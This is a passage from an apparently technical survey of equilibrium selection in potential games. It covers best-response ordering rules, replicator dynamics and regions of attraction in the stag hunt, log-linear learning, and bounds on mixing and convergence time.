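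Hill and colleagues argue that games with a worst-case equilibrium are unlikely to arise because they require fine-tuning. *Paradoxes* adds that after a slight change like this one, the bad equilibrium attracts only a negligible set of starting points. In our example, this is true for gradient learning but not for best responses.

Under continuous gradient descent, each $p_i$ changes at a rate equal to player $i$'s current saving from choosing short, so the sum $\sigma=p_1+p_2+p_3$ changes at rate $4\sigma-0.3$ while no $p_i$ is at 0 or 1. Play can end at all long only if $\sigma$ starts below 0.075, as it does for about one in 14,000 uniformly random starting points. If play instead starts from one of the eight pure outcomes at random, and randomly chosen players make best responses, it ends at all long, the bad equilibrium, with probability $\frac18+\frac38\times\frac13=\frac14$. The first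 term is the chance of starting there. The second covers the three outcomes with a single player on short, from which play returns to all long if that player moves first.

A stable equilibrium can be inefficient. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* points out that learning can settle at a strict equilibrium that is bad for everyone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The order of moves

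With the fee of 0.1, the order of moves can determine which equilibrium is reached. If player 1 is on short and the others are on long, player 1 can save 0.1 by going back to long, and each of the others can save 1.9 by switching to short. Play ends at a total cost of 15 if player 1 moves first, and at 6.3 otherwise.

*The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, 2020) compares rules for choosing which player moves next. A rule's *inefficiency* is the cost of the worst equilibrium it can reach divided by the cost of the best equilibrium that any order of best responses could reach from the same start, maximized over all starts. This ratio is always between 1 and the price of anarchy.

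For example, suppose 100 players each choose one of two links and split its cost equally with its other users. One link costs 98 and has 99 users, who pay 0.99 each. The other costs 1 and has a single user, who pays 1. Each player would gain by switching links alone. If the player with the highest cost moves first, the single user joins the others on the expensive link. Each player then pays 0.98 and would pay 1 on the cheap link, so no one moves again and the total cost stays at 98. If the rule instead picks a player whose best response is the cheap link, that player moves there, the others follow and the total cost falls to 1.

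Feldman and colleagues prove that this second rule, Min-Path, is optimal in all such cost-sharing networks if the players have the same size and the same start and end points. The highest-cost rule can be worse by a factor equal to the number of players, which is the largest factor possible. If players differ even slightly in size, Min-Path can also be worse by a factor that grows linearly with the number of players. If they have different start and end points, its inefficiency can be exponential in the size of the network. In general cost-sharing networks, finding an order that guarantees a better result than the price of anarchy is NP-hard.

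These rules are *local*, meaning that the choice between two players depends only on data about those two. In some games, no local rule helps. If jobs of different lengths choose among $m$ identical machines and the aim is to minimize the load on the fullest machine, every local rule can do as badly as the price of anarchy, $2m/(m+1)$, which is about 1.82 for ten machines. The order of moves still affects speed. Earlier work showed that play stops within one move per job if the longest job always goes first, but can take exponentially many moves if the shortest does.

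### Regions of attraction

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, instead study how often each equilibrium arises from a random start. They use *replicator dynamics*, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, in which a strategy's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the player's average payoff. The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points that lead to it.

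The main example is the *stag hunt*. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium where each hunts hare with probability 1/3.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two hunters' probabilities of hunting hare. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio

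$$\frac{x(1-x)^2}{y(1-y)^2}$$

never changes. Any path that ends at the mixed equilibrium, where $x=y$, must therefore have a ratio of 1 throughout. These paths form the curve $x^2+xy+y^2-2x-2y+1=0$, which separates the two regions. The area on the stag side is 0.2636, so play from a uniformly random start ends at hare with probability

$$\frac{9+2\sqrt3\,\pi}{27}\approx0.7364 .$$

Each hunter's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with 4 at the better equilibrium.

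In other games, much larger regions of starting points lead to the good equilibria. Suppose $n$ jobs choose among $n$ identical machines, and we measure the load on the fullest one. If every job chooses uniformly at random, play is at a mixed equilibrium where this load is of order $\log n/\log\log n$. Panageas and Piliouras prove that almost every starting point leads to one job per machine, the best outcome. In a family of coordination games whose price of anarchy grows without limit, the average result stays within a factor of 1.21 of the best one.

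These averages assume that all starting probabilities are equally likely. Hunters who already trust each other start closer to (stag, stag) and are more likely to end up there.

### Noisy best responses

Occasional mistakes can make the long-run outcome independent of the start. In *log-linear learning*, also called *logit dynamics*, a randomly chosen player revises their strategy at each step, and picks strategy $a$ with probability proportional to

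$$e^{\beta u_i(a,s_{-i})},$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff. With $\beta=0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a best response. For costs, the exponent is negative.

In a potential game, the long-run probability of an outcome $s$ is

$$\pi(s)=\frac{e^{\beta\Phi(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\beta\Phi(s')}} .$$

To check this, take two outcomes $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $e^{\beta(u_i(s')-u_i(s))} = e^{\beta(\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))}$ times the probability of moving back. This factor equals $\pi(s')/\pi(s)$, so under $\pi$ play moves equally often in each direction on average, and the distribution does not change.

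As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the outcomes with the best potential. In the original three-player game with $\beta=1$, all three players choose short 93.9% of the time and all three choose long 0.2% of the time, and the average total cost is 6.45.

The equilibrium with the highest potential is not always the best one for the players. A stag hunt can have a potential of −1 at (stag, stag), 0 at (hare, hare) and −2 when the hunters choose differently, even though both hunters do better at (stag, stag). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) computes the long-run distribution for this game and finds that it concentrates on (hare, hare) as the noise vanishes. The first hunter to deviate loses 1 at (stag, stag) and 2 at (hare, hare), so mistakes upset (stag, stag) more easily.

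The order of moves matters much less here than for exact best responses. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) notes that letting some players move more often does not change the long-run distribution in a potential game, although it can in other games.

However, attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium is selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies large populations that play games with two strategies. If one equilibrium has a higher payoff and the other protects better against a mismatch, the one that noisy best responses select depends on which side of a threshold the players' attitude to risk falls. If one equilibrium is better in both respects, noisy best responses select it regardless of the players' attitude to risk.

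### Low noise or fast convergence

Play concentrates on the equilibrium with the best potential only when noise is low, but at low noise play rarely leaves an equilibrium with a worse potential. The table shows this for the stag hunt. The last column is the average number of steps two hunters take to get from (stag, stag) to (hare, hare).

| $\beta$ | Long-run share of time at (hare, hare) | Average steps to reach it |
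|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 9 |
| 2 | 85% | 18 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 44,000 |

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove general bounds on the *mixing time*, the number of steps until the distribution of play is close to $\pi$ from every start. With $k$ players, at most $m$ strategies each and a difference of $\Delta$ between the highest and lowest potential, it is at most

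$$2mk\,e^{\beta\Delta}\bigl(\ln4+\beta\Delta+k\ln m\bigr).$$

The exponential growth is unavoidable for large $\beta$. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and the potential is lower by $\Delta$ whenever they do not all agree. All-0 and all-1 are equally good, so play should spend equal time at each. But play can move from one to the other only after some player makes a mistake that lowers the potential by $\Delta$, which takes on the order of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ steps.

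If the noise is high enough that $\beta \le c/(k\delta)$ for some constant $c<1$, mixing takes only order $k\log k$ steps. Here $\delta$ is the most that a single switch can change the potential. Any two outcomes are at most $k$ switches apart, so their potentials differ by at most $k\delta$. The best outcome is then less than $e$ times as likely as the worst, so play barely favors outcomes with better potential.

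The worst equilibrium of the three-player game does not cause such delays, because a player can leave it without any loss. If players break ties at random and almost never make mistakes, play moves from all long to all short in seven steps on average. With the fee of 0.1, a player can leave only by making a mistake that raises their cost by 0.1, but such mistakes are still common unless $\beta$ is well above 10.

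Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum in general potential games. Payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1, and each player has $m\ge4$ strategies. Let $\Gamma$ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest value of the potential. It is enough to choose

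$$\beta=\frac{\ln(4m^k/\varepsilon)}{\max\{\varepsilon/2,\Gamma\}},$$

and the number of steps is then at most of order $k^2m^5e^{4\beta}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed game and small enough ε, this is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, whereas earlier bounds for special classes were exponential. But the power is $4/\Gamma$, which is large if the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best. For five players with four strategies each, $\Gamma=0.5$ and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds $10^{41}$ steps, although a planner could find the maximum by checking 1,024 outcomes.

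The bound is exponential in the number of players. Maddux and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in general because finding a near-maximum of the potential is NP-hard. The learning rules in earlier sections avoid this obstacle because they only have to reach some equilibrium, even one with low potential.

Selection is faster in some games. If the players are interchangeable, so that the potential depends only on how many of them choose each strategy, the bound is polynomial in their number. In coordination games on a network, Auletta and colleagues bound the mixing time by an exponential in $\beta$ and the network's *cutwidth*. The cutwidth is the largest number of links passing over any gap in a line of the players, when they are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 2 for a ring of any size, but about $k^2/4$ if all $k$ players are linked to one another. On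 a ring, a group that adopts the better strategy can grow one player at a time at its edges, but if everyone is linked, a large part of the population must switch by mistake before the rest want to follow.
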